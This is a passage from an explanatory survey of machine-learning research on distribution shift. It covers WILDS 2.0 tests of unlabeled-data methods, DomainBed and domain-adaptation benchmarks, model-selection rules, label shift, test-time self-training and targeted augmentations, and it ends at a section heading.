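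GlobalWheat has unlabeled images for only 9 of its 21 test sessions, all 9 in the United States and Mexico. The score is an average over all 21 sessions, so more than half of it comes from Australian and Canadian sessions that have no unlabeled images.

In iWildCam, 108,452 of the extra images (13%) have labels that don't occur in the labeled training and test sets. A model can only predict classes it has learned, so any pseudo-label for these images is wrong.

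### Where each method could run

Sagawa and colleagues ran 35 of the 56 possible combinations of seven methods and eight datasets. They ran no method on all eight. Pseudo-Label came closest, with seven.

CORAL and DANN have no results on GlobalWheat, because they do not carry over easily to object detection, or on CivilComments, because its labeled and unlabeled comments come from the same distribution. Pseudo-Label needs classes, so it was not run on PovertyMap, where the model predicts a number. FixMatch and SwAV depend on augmentation, so they were run only on iWildCam, Camelyon17, FMoW and PovertyMap. Noisy Student was run on every dataset except the two text datasets, but without augmentation on GlobalWheat and the molecule dataset. Masked language modeling was run only on text.

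For simplicity, Sagawa and colleagues did not augment the wheat photos. Augmentation was possible in principle, but shifting or cropping a photo moves or removes the boxes that mark the wheat heads, so the labels would have to change with the image.

### Tuning and computation

For each method on each dataset, Sagawa and colleagues drew 10 random hyperparameter settings and kept the one that scored best on a labeled OOD validation set, which they also used to decide when to stop training. In Camelyon17, for example, the validation patches come from a fourth hospital and the test patches from a fifth, so tuning uses no labels from the test hospital. Sagawa and colleagues then repeated the chosen setting with 3 to 10 random seeds, depending on the dataset. They ran more than 600 experiments, which took about 7,000 GPU hours.

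Trying ten settings per method covers the options for a simple method better than those for a complicated one. ERM had only its learning rate to tune, while DANN had two learning rates, the penalty weight λ and the ratio of unlabeled to labeled examples in a batch. The search also drew λ from between 0.1 and 10, so DANN and CORAL could not turn off their penalties and reduce to ERM when matching did harm.

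Other choices favored the adaptation methods. They processed about twice as many batches as ERM, and SwAV's pre-training took another three days on four GPUs for each dataset. (Sagawa and colleagues did not tune the pre-training itself, for either SwAV or masked language modeling, so a better setting may exist.)

### Results

The table gives OOD scores in each dataset's metric, with the standard deviation across seeds in parentheses. ERM includes strong augmentation on the first four datasets. The pre-training column shows SwAV for images and masked language modeling for text. The last column is a control in which ERM was also trained on the true labels of the "unlabeled" data.

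| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | DANN | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | Noisy Student | Pre-training | ERM with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 32.2 (1.2) | 27.9 (0.4) | 31.9 (1.4) | 30.3 (0.4) | 31.0 (1.3) | 32.1 (0.7) | 29.0 (2.0) | 44.0 (2.3) |
| Camelyon17 | 82.0 (7.4) | 77.9 (6.6) | 68.4 (9.2) | 67.7 (8.2) | 71.0 (4.9) | 86.7 (1.7) | 91.4 (2.0) | – |
| FMoW | 34.8 (1.5) | 34.1 (0.6) | 34.6 (1.7) | 33.7 (0.2) | 32.1 (2.0) | 37.8 (0.6) | 36.3 (1.0) | 58.7 (1.4) |
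| PovertyMap | 0.49 (0.06) | 0.36 (0.08) | 0.33 (0.10) | – | 0.30 (0.11) | 0.42 (0.11) | 0.45 (0.05) | – |
| GlobalWheat | 50.5 (1.7) | – | – | 42.7 (4.8) | – | 49.3 (3.7) | – | – |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 28.3 (0.1) | 26.6 (0.2) | 20.4 (0.8) | 19.7 (0.1) | – | 27.5 (0.1) | – | – |
| CivilComments | 66.6 (1.6) | – | – | 66.9 (2.6) | – | – | 65.7 (2.3) | 69.4 (0.6) |
| Amazon | 54.2 (0.8) | 53.3 (0.0) | 53.3 (0.0) | 52.3 (1.1) | – | – | 53.9 (0.7) | 56.4 (0.8) |

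Unlabeled data clearly helped on only two datasets, Camelyon17 and FMoW, and only with Noisy Student and SwAV. Sagawa and colleagues reported that elsewhere, many methods did about as well as ERM or worse.

The four gains are not equally certain. On FMoW, Noisy Student leads ERM by 3.0 points, which is more than three standard errors even if there were only three seeds. SwAV leads by 1.5 points, which is between one and three standard errors, depending on the number of seeds. On Camelyon17, SwAV leads by 9.4 points, or two to four standard errors. Noisy Student leads by 4.7 points, but that is only one or two standard errors because ERM's accuracy varies so much.

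This variation matters to a hospital that trains only one model with ERM, because that model could score well below the mean. On Camelyon17, the range within one standard deviation of the mean is about 75% to 89% for ERM and 89% to 93% for SwAV. In *get started*, the WILDS developers advise against prototyping methods on Camelyon17 alone because test scores vary so much between seeds.

The remaining datasets include both ties and clear losses. Noisy Student is practically tied with ERM on iWildCam, and its deficit on GlobalWheat is well within the noise. On molecules, scores hardly vary between seeds, so all four methods are clearly worse than ERM, with DANN and Pseudo-Label trailing it by about 8 points. Pseudo-Label's 0.3-point lead over ERM on CivilComments is far too small to count as a gain.

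Scores on the source domains would not have revealed all the losses. On Camelyon17, FixMatch and Pseudo-Label both reached 91.3% in-distribution, slightly above ERM's 90.6%, but scored 11 and 14 points below ERM at the test hospital. On PovertyMap, the other methods also did worse than ERM in-distribution, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.61 against ERM's 0.66.

### Augmentation without unlabeled data

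Most of these methods use strong augmentation, which ERM can use too. Sagawa and colleagues therefore ran ERM with and without it, so that gains from augmentation would not be attributed to unlabeled data.

On Camelyon17, where random color changes imitate differences in staining, augmentation raised ERM from 70.8% to 82.0%. Augmentation alone accounts for a little over half of the 20.6-point difference between SwAV and ERM without augmentation. It had a much smaller effect on iWildCam (30.6 to 32.2) and FMoW (33.7 to 34.8), and almost none on PovertyMap (0.50 to 0.49).

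The ERM baseline for CivilComments improved for a different reason. In WILDS 2.0, toxic and non-toxic comments were sampled equally often during training, and the baseline's worst-group accuracy was 66.6%, up from 56.0% in the original WILDS results. Batch size also changed, so class balancing may not explain the whole difference. No method gained close to 10 points from unlabeled comments.

Camelyon17 also differs in its starting weights, which this control doesn't address. The networks for iWildCam, FMoW and GlobalWheat started from weights trained on ImageNet photographs, but the Camelyon17 network started from scratch, so SwAV was its only pre-training. Some of the 9.4-point gain may therefore come from pre-training of any kind rather than from images of the test hospital. A run that started from ImageNet weights, or applied SwAV only to source hospitals, would have helped to separate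 the two effects.

### Checking the code on DomainNet

Faulty implementations could also explain the poor results. Sagawa and colleagues checked theirs on DomainNet by training on labeled photos and unlabeled sketches, then testing on other sketches. ERM reached 35.9% accuracy. FixMatch reached 50.2%, Noisy Student 39.7%, DANN 39.4%, SwAV 38.2% and Pseudo-Label 36.1%. CORAL, at 33.6%, was the only method below ERM.

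This makes a serious bug unlikely for most of the methods. The evidence is weaker for Pseudo-Label, because its gain of 0.2 points is within the noise and its score is below the 40.6% that earlier work reported. It provides no evidence that CORAL was implemented correctly.

Sagawa and colleagues also chose hyperparameters differently in the two experiments. For DomainNet, they followed common practice and tuned on labeled sketches, which a real user would not have. They acknowledge that this overstates performance. So the contrast between DomainNet and WILDS could partly reflect the easier tuning, not only the kind of shift.

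FixMatch beat ERM by 14 points on the DomainNet sketches but scored 11 points below it on tissue slides. It scored below ERM on all four WILDS datasets where it was tested, so picking a method from the DomainNet results would have been a mistake for each of them.

### Training with the true labels

For four datasets, Sagawa and colleagues made the "unlabeled" data by hiding existing labels. They could therefore restore those labels and train ERM on this data together with the labeled data, which imitates self-training with perfect pseudo-labels.

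With true labels for the additional images, worst-region accuracy on FMoW rose from 34.8% to 58.7%, and macro F1 on iWildCam rose from 32.2 to 44.0. The iWildCam experiment excluded images with unfamiliar labels and doubled the training time. Noisy Student, which used predicted labels instead, achieved about an eighth of this gain on FMoW and none of it on iWildCam.

Sagawa and colleagues call these scores informal upper bounds for self-training. The scores don't show what unlabeled data could achieve, because true labels can reveal a change in P(y|x) that unlabeled images cannot.

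The text datasets had much less room for improvement. True labels added only 2.8 points on CivilComments and 2.2 on Amazon, so even perfect pseudo-labels would not have helped much. The gain on Amazon stayed small with more data. A run using the true ratings of 2.9 million reviews by extra reviewers, about ten times as many reviews as the test reviewers had supplied, reached only 54.7%.

The other four datasets have no such control. But the mixed-to-test comparisons from the original WILDS show that some labeled target data would help on GlobalWheat and PovertyMap, so the methods failed on those two datasets even though there was room to improve.

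### Why most methods failed

Sagawa and colleagues offer several explanations, but they designed no experiment to test any of them. The controls are relevant to some of the explanations.

They point out that Noisy Student and SwAV, the successful methods, rely heavily on augmentation, which is well developed for photographs but not for text or molecules. The results partly fit this explanation. Camelyon17 and FMoW, the two datasets with gains, both had augmentation, and Noisy Student lost a little on wheat and molecules, where it had none. But iWildCam and PovertyMap also had augmentation, and nothing beat ERM on either, so augmentation may be necessary for these methods but is evidently not sufficient. Running Noisy Student on Camelyon17 and FMoW without augmentation would test whether it is necessary.

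The lack of images from the test cameras is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the methods' poor results on iWildCam. Images from the same extra cameras improved the score by 11.8 points when they had correct labels, so the problem must lie at least partly in the pseudo-labels or in how the methods use the images. The 13% of images with unfamiliar labels could be one cause. Still, target data may well be more valuable than extra data. Sagawa and colleagues note that FixMatch was originally successful with labeled and unlabeled data from the same distribution, whereas here every camera is different. On Amazon, true ratings from the test reviewers helped more than ten times as many ratings from other people did.

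PovertyMap differs from the other image datasets in two ways: the model predicts a number instead of a class, and the satellite images have more channels than red, green and blue. Methods based on pseudo-labels were designed for classification, so regression could plausibly explain why they did worse than ERM. But Sagawa and colleagues observe that SwAV also scored below ERM, even though its pre-training doesn't involve the final task. Its deficit of 0.04 is smaller than the spread between runs, so this is only mild evidence against the regression explanation. The extra channels could also be the cause, but that is conjecture. Every method also did worse than ERM in the source countries, so the problem was not specific to the shift.

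Tuning may matter more than either. Adaptation methods have more hyperparameters than ERM, and Sagawa and colleagues found that these can greatly affect OOD scores. Their validation data come from neither the source nor the target, so the settings that score best on validation may do poorly on the test. *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, a study of iWildCam and FMoW, found only a weak correlation between validation and test scores on iWildCam, and found that minor hyperparameter changes improved the baseline by a relatively large margin, mainly on FMoW. Both findings make it plausible that a search over 10 settings missed good ones, both for ERM and for the adaptation methods. One could measure the loss in performance by retuning each method on labeled target data and comparing the scores. Sagawa and colleagues did this for DomainNet but not for WILDS.

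They also suggest that updating pseudo-labels in every batch, as FixMatch and Pseudo-Label do, hurts performance. Noisy Student updates them only after a model has finished training, and it beat both methods on every WILDS dataset where they can be compared. But it differs from them in other ways too, including how it handles batch statistics. The image networks rescale their activations using the average and spread of each batch. CORAL, DANN, Pseudo-Label and FixMatch computed these from labeled and unlabeled images mixed together, while Noisy Student and SwAV kept the two apart. On Camelyon17 and FMoW, the four methods that mixed them scored below ERM, and the other two scored above it. Mixing doesn't always prevent good results, since FixMatch was the best method on DomainNet. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of mixed batches from that of frequent updates.

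For text, Sagawa and colleagues expected more from masked language modeling, since earlier work had found it useful. They suggest this is because the earlier work used biomedical and computer-science papers, which are unlike the language model's pretraining text, whereas online comments and product reviews are fairly similar to it. They also note that CivilComments and Amazon measure accuracy on groups for which models do poorly, rather than adaptation to a new kind of text. The small gains from true labels support the second explanation, but the first is untested.

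### The age of the result and later scores

The 2021 experiment used ResNet and DenseNet image classifiers from 2016 and 2017, the text model DistilBERT from 2019, and adaptation methods from 2013 to 2020. Sagawa and colleagues mention that newer domain-invariant methods often do better than CORAL and DANN, and that methods designed for several source and target domains might suit WILDS better. The result is therefore good evidence about a representative set of methods from that time, used with medium-sized networks, but it doesn't show that unlabeled data are of little use in general.

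Koh and colleagues set up public leaderboards for later results. Version 2.0 left the labeled data and metrics unchanged, so the WILDS maintainers treat scores from before and after it as directly comparable. Wizwand, an independent website, also collects published scores, but its lists do not replace the official leaderboards. Their entries come from papers that used different networks and tuning, so small differences between scores mean little.

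For iWildCam, Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)* has entries from 2022 and 2023. The highest score is 46.0, from FLYP, a technique for fine-tuning large pre-trained models. ERM with a large vision transformer scored 41.4, which is 9 points above ERM in the 2021 experiment and above every listed method that used a smaller network. Changing the network thus raised the score far more than any of the seven adaptation methods had. In new runs, FixMatch scored 35.2 and ERM 33.3, reversing their order in the 2021 experiment. The finding that nothing beats ERM on iWildCam therefore probably depended too much on training details to be treated as a fixed property of the dataset.

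On Camelyon17, both unlabeled data and better augmentation have since produced higher scores. In Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)*, whose latest entries date from July 2024, a self-supervised vision transformer leads with 95.4%. Plain supervised training (ERM) with augmentation designed for the task is fourth, at 92.1%. That is slightly above the 91.4% that SwAV, the best adaptation method in the original experiment, scored in 2021.

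## Comparisons in other benchmark suites and the choice of model settings

Most adaptation methods did no better than ERM in the WILDS 2.0 experiment, but that was one experiment with one way of choosing hyperparameters. Other researchers have compared ERM with specialized methods on other datasets, and several measured how much the results depend on model selection.

### DomainBed: training without target data

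*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a suite of seven image datasets for domain generalization. Rotated MNIST and Colored MNIST alter handwritten digits. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet mix photographs with drawings and other styles. VLCS combines four photo collections, and Terra Incognita contains camera-trap photos from several locations. Each domain in a dataset served in turn as the test domain for models trained on the others.

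The comparison covered ERM and eight specialized methods. DANN, CORAL, C-DANN and MMD match features between training domains only, because no target data are available. C-DANN matches them class by class, and MMD uses another measure of distance. IRM (invariant risk minimization) searches for features on which the same linear classifier is best in every domain. Group DRO gives more weight to domains with larger errors, Mixup trains on blends of images from two domains, and MLDG simulates domain shifts during training.

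Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and test domain. They ran the whole study three times, each time with new settings, starting weights and data splits, so their standard errors include variation from the random search. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

Choosing among the 20 settings needs labeled data, and in domain generalization there are none from the test domain. The study compared three selection rules:

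- **Training-domain validation.** Hold back 20% of each training domain and keep the model with the highest accuracy on the pooled held-back data. This makes sense if the test domain resembles the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out.** For each setting, train several models, each without one of the training domains, and test each model on the domain it lacks. Keep the setting with the best average and retrain on all training domains. This treats the domains as random draws from one population.
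- **Oracle.** Keep the model with the highest accuracy on labeled data from the test domain. A real user doesn't have these labels. To limit the advantage, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz checked each setting only once, at the end of training.

The table gives average accuracy over test domains.

| Dataset | ERM, training-domain validation | Eight other methods, same rule | ERM, leave-one-domain-out | ERM, oracle |
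|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 51.5–52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.9–98.1 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 76.7–78.7 | 76.8 | 77.8 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 82.8–86.0 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Office-Home | 67.5 | 65.4–69.0 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 46.1–49.3 | 46.2 | 52.7 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 33.7–41.8 | 40.8 | 41.6 |
| Average | 67.0 | 65.5–67.2 | 63.8 | 68.9 |

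No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the rules. The largest lead was 0.9 points, for MMD under leave-one-domain-out, and it came entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets MMD averaged 68.4% and ERM 68.7%.

With training-domain validation, Mixup beat ERM by 1.5 points on Office-Home and DANN beat it by 1.3 points on VLCS, each by about three standard errors. But with 56 such comparisons, chance could produce a few differences of this size, and DANN also scored 2.1 points below ERM on Office-Home and 2.8 below on DomainNet. The largest differences were losses on DomainNet, where group DRO scored 7.5 points below ERM and IRM 5.5 points below.

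ERM also beat the best published results by 0.8 to 2.0 points on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison. They credit a larger network, strong augmentation, careful tuning and, on Rotated MNIST, more training data. Earlier papers had therefore probably compared new methods with a weak version of ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't claim to have refuted those papers, since the other methods might also improve with a better setup. In their own experiments, however, no method was clearly ahead even with the better setup.

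### How many points the selection rule is worth

ERM's average ranges from 63.8% to 68.9% depending on the model selection rule. This 5.1-point range is larger than the gap between methods, since all nine differ by at most 1.7 points under training-domain validation. Most of the 5.1 points come from Colored MNIST. Without it, ERM averages 69.5% with training-domain validation, 68.7% with leave-one-domain-out and 70.7% with the oracle, a range of 2.0 points. On the remaining datasets, the effect of the rule varies from 0.1 points on Rotated MNIST to 6.5 on Terra Incognita.

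Colored MNIST shows how a selection rule can hide the benefit of a method. The relation between a digit's color and its label changes from domain to domain, so color is a spurious correlation. IRM should learn to ignore color, yet with training-domain validation it scored 51.8%, against 52.0% for ERM. With the oracle, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. Color helps predict the label in the training domains, so a model that ignores it tends to score lower on validation data from those domains than a model that relies on it. The search found better settings for IRM, but a user without target labels could not have identified them.

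Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a domain generalization method is incomplete unless its designers say how to choose its hyperparameters. They also doubt that all seven datasets are realistic, because someone who wanted to classify cartoons would probably just label a few cartoons.

### Adaptation with unlabeled target data

DomainBed provides little evidence about unsupervised domain adaptation, because its methods never receive target images. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2021) tests adaptation methods from 20 papers, along with some simpler baselines and combinations. It uses 19 pairs of source and target domains: one pair of digit datasets, six from Office31 (Amazon product photos, webcam photos and digital SLR photos) and twelve from Office-Home.

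Each method was run with 100 random settings, each tried once with the features before the classifier and once with the features just before the classifier's final layer. The setting with the highest accuracy on labeled target images was selected, then tested on separate target images. The source-only model, which is ERM, was selected using only source data, so the comparison favors adaptation. The table gives some of the results, including how many of the 29 methods and combinations scored below the source-only model.

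| Source and target | Source-only | DANN | Best method | Number below source-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M (digits on colored backgrounds) | 57.7 | 93.8 | 95.9 | 1 |
| Amazon to webcam | 77.4 | 91.7 | 93.8 | 1 |
| Webcam to Amazon | 73.2 | 73.5 | 76.1 | 20 |
| Average of six Office31 pairs | 81.3 | 86.7 | 88.7 | 2 |
| Average of twelve Office-Home pairs | 62.6 | 65.7 | 69.8 | 7 |

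Adaptation helped on average, but by less than earlier papers suggested. For the most favorable pair in Office-Home, papers from 2021 reported that the best method led source-only training by an average of 32.5 points, while Musgrave and colleagues measured a lead of 12.7. The lead over DANN, a method from 2016, shrank from 20.3 points to 7.9. Stricter testing may explain some of the difference, since earlier papers usually reported accuracy on the same target images that the method trained on.

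The gains also depended on the direction of the shift. Adapting from Amazon photos to webcam photos raised accuracy by up to 16.4 points, but in the opposite direction the best gain was 2.9 points and most methods lowered accuracy. An average over Office31 does not show this difference.

All these gains rely on target labels for tuning, which was common practice. Of the 35 papers with official code that Musgrave and colleagues examined, 33 used target labels for model selection in their code. Eight papers described a selection rule that needs no target labels, but none used that rule in its code.

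To see what would happen without target labels, Musgrave and colleagues tried three scores that need none, on 11 of the 19 pairs:

- **Information maximization (IM)** rewards confident predictions that are spread over many classes.
- **Deep embedded validation (DEV)** measures the loss on labeled source images, giving more weight to those that look like target images.
- **Soft neighborhood density (SND)** rewards target features that have many close neighbors.

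They first discarded any model whose source accuracy was below 98% of the source-only model's, then used each score to choose among the remaining methods, settings and checkpoints. Averaged over the 11 pairs, the models chosen by IM reached 68.7%, compared with 82.6% for the best available models. For DEV, the figures were 67.5% and 82.4%. On every pair, SND chose models that did no better than chance, probably because it gives its highest scores to models that map all target images to the same place.

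The source-only models averaged 71.5% on these 11 pairs, so someone who chose an adapted model by IM or DEV would on average have done slightly worse than someone who didn't adapt at all. (The scores come from different target images, so the difference is approximate.)

The loss is smaller for someone who has already chosen a method and only needs to choose its settings. With settings chosen by DEV, MCC, a method that penalizes confusion between classes, lost 3.3 points on average, about half of its average gain on Office31 (6.6 points) and Office-Home (7.2 points). DANN lost 5.5 points with DEV and 9.3 with IM, at least as much as its average gains of 5.4 and 3.1 points on the same two datasets.

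### Changing the label frequencies

Office31, Office-Home and similar datasets have roughly the same label frequencies in every domain. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when these frequencies change along with the appearance of the inputs. They used 56 source–target pairs from 14 image, text and tabular datasets, including Camelyon17, FMoW and CivilComments from WILDS. They left each pair's source data unchanged and resampled the target data to five levels of label shift, from none to severe, with two random draws per level. They trained over 30,000 models on the resulting 560 shifts.

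They selected models using only held-out source data. They tuned the learning rate and weight penalty for the source-only model and reused those values for every adaptation method, taking the other hyperparameters from the original papers. A real user could follow this procedure, but it gives source-only training an advantage.

Adaptation methods often beat source-only training when label frequencies changed little or not at all. Under the most severe shifts, almost all of them did worse than source-only training; the main exception on images was Noisy Student. Zhao and colleagues had shown theoretically that methods that match features should fail this way, and Garg and colleagues also found the failure in self-training and test-time adaptation.

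They then added two corrections that work with almost any adaptation method. During training, they resampled the source data to contain equal numbers of each class, and did the same for the target data using pseudo-labels. After training, they estimated the target label frequencies w and adjusted the model's probabilities:

p′(j|x) = w_j p(j|x) / Σ_k w_k p(k|x)

For example, a model might give a photo a probability of 0.6 for impala and 0.4 for zebra. If impala make up an estimated 20% of the target and zebra 80%, the adjusted probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73, and the prediction changes to zebra. The usual ways of estimating w assume that each class looks the same in both domains. That isn't true here, but the estimates still helped.

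The two corrections often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points under large label shifts and changed it by less than 0.5 points when there was no label shift. With these corrections, most adaptation methods beat source-only training even under severe shift. FixMatch did best on images and C-DANN on tabular data. On text, the best method was source-only training with its probabilities adjusted to the estimated label frequencies.

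Stopping training at the highest target accuracy instead of the highest source accuracy raised scores by about 2 points on images and 8 on tabular data. Batch size also affected results. Garg and colleagues could not reproduce SENTRY's published results on Office-Home until they matched the original batch size, a change that also improved FixMatch significantly.

### Self-training on ImageNet-scale shifts

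Rusak and colleagues are much more positive about adaptation. They took models that others had trained, often on very large datasets, and adapted them to unlabeled test images without source data. On ImageNet-C, the benchmark of corrupted photographs, self-training with the robust loss reduced the error score of a standard ResNet-50 from 76.7 to 50.5. (The score is relative to the errors of AlexNet, an older network.) For the strongest model they tested, a much larger EfficientNet trained with Noisy Student on 300 million extra images, the score fell from 28.3 to 22.0. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, the error rate fell from 63.8% to 54.1% for the ResNet-50 and from 23.5% to 17.4% for the EfficientNet.

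Rusak and colleagues chose their hyperparameters on four types of corruption that the test doesn't include, then used the same settings on ImageNet-R, so these gains don't come from tuning on the test shifts. They needed labeled images with those four corruptions, but these are easy to make by corrupting labeled photographs.

Corruptions may be unusually easy to adapt to. Blur or noise changes the average and spread of a network's activations, and a network with batch normalization can correct for this by recomputing these statistics on the test images. Doing this without pseudo-labels reduced the ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 62.2, more than half of the total gain. On corrupted versions of small photographs, entropy minimization reduced the error of a network with batch normalization from 25.8% to 13.1%, but only from 18.6% to 18.0% for the same design with group normalization.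 Pseudo-labels can also make a large difference. Recomputing the statistics did nothing for a ResNeXt model trained on 3.5 billion images, while self-training lowered its score from 51.7 to 40.9.

The method was less reliable on a wider range of styles. Rusak and colleagues built ImageNet-D from the DomainNet images whose classes are also in ImageNet. The table shows error rates before and after adaptation.

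| Style | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|
| Real photos | 40.1 → 37.3 | 29.2 → 27.9 |
| Paintings | 65.1 → 57.8 | 42.7 → 40.9 |
| Clip art | 76.0 → 63.6 | 45.0 → 37.9 |
| Sketches | 82.0 → 73.0 | 56.4 → 51.5 |
| Infographics | 89.6 → 85.1 | 77.9 → 94.3 |
| Quick drawings | 99.2 → 99.8 | 98.4 → 99.4 |

Rusak and colleagues suspect that adaptation fails when the error rate is so high that the pseudo-labels are poor. This explanation fits the results on quick drawings but not on infographics, where the EfficientNet started with fewer errors than the ResNet-50 and still got much worse after adaptation. A user without labels might not notice such a failure, because self-training makes models overconfident. On ImageNet-C, self-training raised the ResNet-50's average calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, from 2.3 to 10.6.

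Rusak and colleagues also tried self-training on three WILDS datasets. It helped on Camelyon17 but not on RxRx1 or FMoW. They attribute this difference to the target data, since Camelyon17's test images all come from one hospital, while the other two test sets mix several domains. That may be part of the reason, but adaptation worked on ImageNet-R, which also mixes many styles.

### When the link between source and label reverses

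ERM does badly when a dataset combines several sources and the label frequencies within each source later change. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, call this provenance shift. For example, a clinic may at first supply notes mainly from patients with suspected drug abuse, and later from all its patients. A model that treats the clinic's writing style as evidence of drug abuse will then make many mistakes.

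Tan and colleagues simulated this shift with two datasets of clinical notes and one of online posts, each drawn from two sources. In training, 20% of the examples from one source and 80% from the other were positive. The OOD test reversed these percentages but kept the overall frequencies of the labels and of the sources the same. They tried 16 random settings for each method on each dataset and chose among them by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

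| Method | Drug abuse (notes) | Mortality (notes) | Hate speech (posts) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83 | 37 | 51 | 57 |
| Upsampling | 87 | 47 | 58 | 64 |
| Downsampling | 87 | 47 | 61 | 65 |
| LISA | 87 | 42 | 56 | 62 |
| IRM | 85 | 40 | 51 | 59 |
| DANN | 85 | 36 | 52 | 57 |

These are worst-group accuracies in percent, so on the mortality task ERM did worse than a coin toss for its worst group. Tan and colleagues also checked ERM's OOD accuracy throughout training, and it never came close to its in-distribution accuracy. They call this a failure of oracle selection, but they used the oracle only to choose when to stop training. They still chose the hyperparameters using ordinary validation data, so the experiment doesn't show that every ERM setting would fail.

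Resampling the training data worked best. Upsampling repeats examples and downsampling discards them until source and label are no longer correlated. LISA, which blends selected pairs of examples, and DFR, which retrains the last layer on balanced data, also did better than ERM on average. The other 13 methods averaged between 56% and 59%, about the same as ERM. Resampling is still plain supervised training, but it requires knowing which source each training example came from.

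It also needs enough examples in the smallest group, as does selection by worst-group accuracy. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared corrections for spurious correlations in images when such examples are scarce, including in the validation data, and found that this scarcity made hyperparameter tuning unreliable. Unlike Tan and colleagues, they found that a specialized method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, improved generalization fairly consistently. It adds altered images to the training set to break the spurious correlation. Both studies got their best results with methods that change the training data.

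### Does tuning explain the disagreements?

The studies agree that no specialized method is best on every shift, and that ERM is a much stronger baseline when it has the same network, augmentation and tuning effort as the other methods. Their results differ on how much unlabeled target data help. In the WILDS 2.0 experiment, such data clearly helped on only two of eight datasets, while Musgrave et al. and Rusak et al. found gains on most of their shifts.

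Tuning explains part of this. Musgrave and colleagues found average gains when they used target labels to choose settings, but those gains disappeared when they chose among all methods by IM or DEV. The gains on DomainNet in the WILDS 2.0 study also depended on target labels.

But tuning probably doesn't explain everything. Rusak and colleagues got large gains without tuning on the test shifts. Garg and colleagues selected models on source data alone, yet FixMatch often beat source-only training on images when label frequencies were stable. In WILDS 2.0, model selection used labeled data from a shifted domain, which should be more informative than source data, and FixMatch still scored below ERM on all four datasets where it was tested. Access to labels can't explain why FixMatch did worse there, though the small search of 10 settings might.

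Results also vary widely within single studies, where the tuning procedure was the same throughout. With one set of hyperparameters, self-training reduced the ResNet-50's errors on clip art by 12.4 points and slightly increased them on quick drawings. Tuning could still be a cause, since some settings may suit one shift better than another. But Musgrave and colleagues tuned separately for each pair of domains, using target labels, and most methods still did no better than source-only training from webcam to Amazon photos. In that experiment, at least, the kind of shift seems to matter more than the choice of settings.

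## Larger pre-trained models and task-specific augmentation

Later work beat the ERM scores of 2020 and 2021 by wide margins, even on iWildCam, where none of the seven adaptation methods in WILDS 2.0 had helped. Most of the improvement came from augmentations designed for one particular shift and from starting weights produced by much larger pre-training, both of which are compatible with plain supervised training. Specialized fine-tuning methods also beat ERM when both start from such weights, partly because ordinary fine-tuning damages features learned in pre-training.

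### Designing an augmentation for one shift

Flips, crops and other generic augmentations mostly change things that vary as much within a domain as between domains. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, started instead from what differs between domains. They sort the features of an input into four kinds, illustrated here with camera-trap photos:

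- **Object features** predict the label and don't depend on the domain, such as the shape of the animal.
- **Noise** does neither, such as the direction the animal faces.
- **Robust domain features** differ between domains and predict the label everywhere, such as the habitat.
- **Spurious domain features** differ between domains but are no help in a new one, such as the exact position of the trees.

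A targeted augmentation randomizes the spurious domain features and leaves the rest unchanged. For iWildCam, Gao and colleagues cut out the animal and pasted it onto a background from another training camera, but only if that camera had also photographed the same species. An elephant could therefore appear in front of different trees but not in a Guatemalan forest. For Camelyon17, they randomly varied the colors of the two dyes on the slides without changing the shape of the cells.

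Spurious features are a problem because the training data contain few domains, and more photos from the same cameras don't solve it. A model can recognize a camera by its trees and remember which species live there, which works only at cameras it knows. Gao and colleagues analyzed this in a linear model with D training domains and unlimited data from each. There are p domain features, of which r are robust. The excess error is the expected error beyond that of the best linear model, and C is a constant that depends on how much the robust features matter:

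- ERM: at least C(1 − D/p), when D is smaller than p
- randomizing all domain features: exactly C
- randomizing only the spurious ones: falls roughly as (log D)/D once D is large enough relative to r

With the values from their simulations, 5 robust and 500 spurious features, and D set to 243, the number of training cameras in iWildCam, the bounds put ERM's excess error at 0.52C or more and that of targeted augmentation at 0.04C or less. Photographs don't fit the linear model behind these bounds, so the numbers only illustrate why removing every difference between domains can be a mistake. Doing so discards useful information about habitat along with irrelevant details such as individual trees.

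On iWildCam, the targeted augmentation raised OOD macro F1 from 30.2 to 36.5. The best of the other methods, which included generic augmentations, DANN, CORAL and IRM, reached 33.3. On Camelyon17, targeted augmentation raised accuracy from 65.2% to 90.5%, while the best alternative reached 75.3%. Gao and colleagues also built BirdCalls, a dataset of bird recordings. Pasting calls onto other recordings from the same region and varying the microphone gain raised macro F1 on this dataset from 27.8 to 37.8.

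Preserving the robust features accounted for part of these gains. Pasting animals onto backgrounds from any camera gave a score of 34.7 on iWildCam, and pasting bird calls onto recordings from any region gave 33.7 on BirdCalls.

The Camelyon17 result is about as good as SwAV's 91.4% in WILDS 2.0, where generic augmentation had already brought ERM to 82.0%. It needed no unlabeled slides from the test hospital, but it relied on someone knowing that hospitals differ in their stains. A pathologist can reasonably be expected to know this, though the same approach can't protect against a difference that nobody anticipated. The designers of these augmentations also worked with well-known benchmarks whose shifts other researchers had already described, which is easier than predicting how the next hospital will differ.

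### Combining augmentation with pre-training

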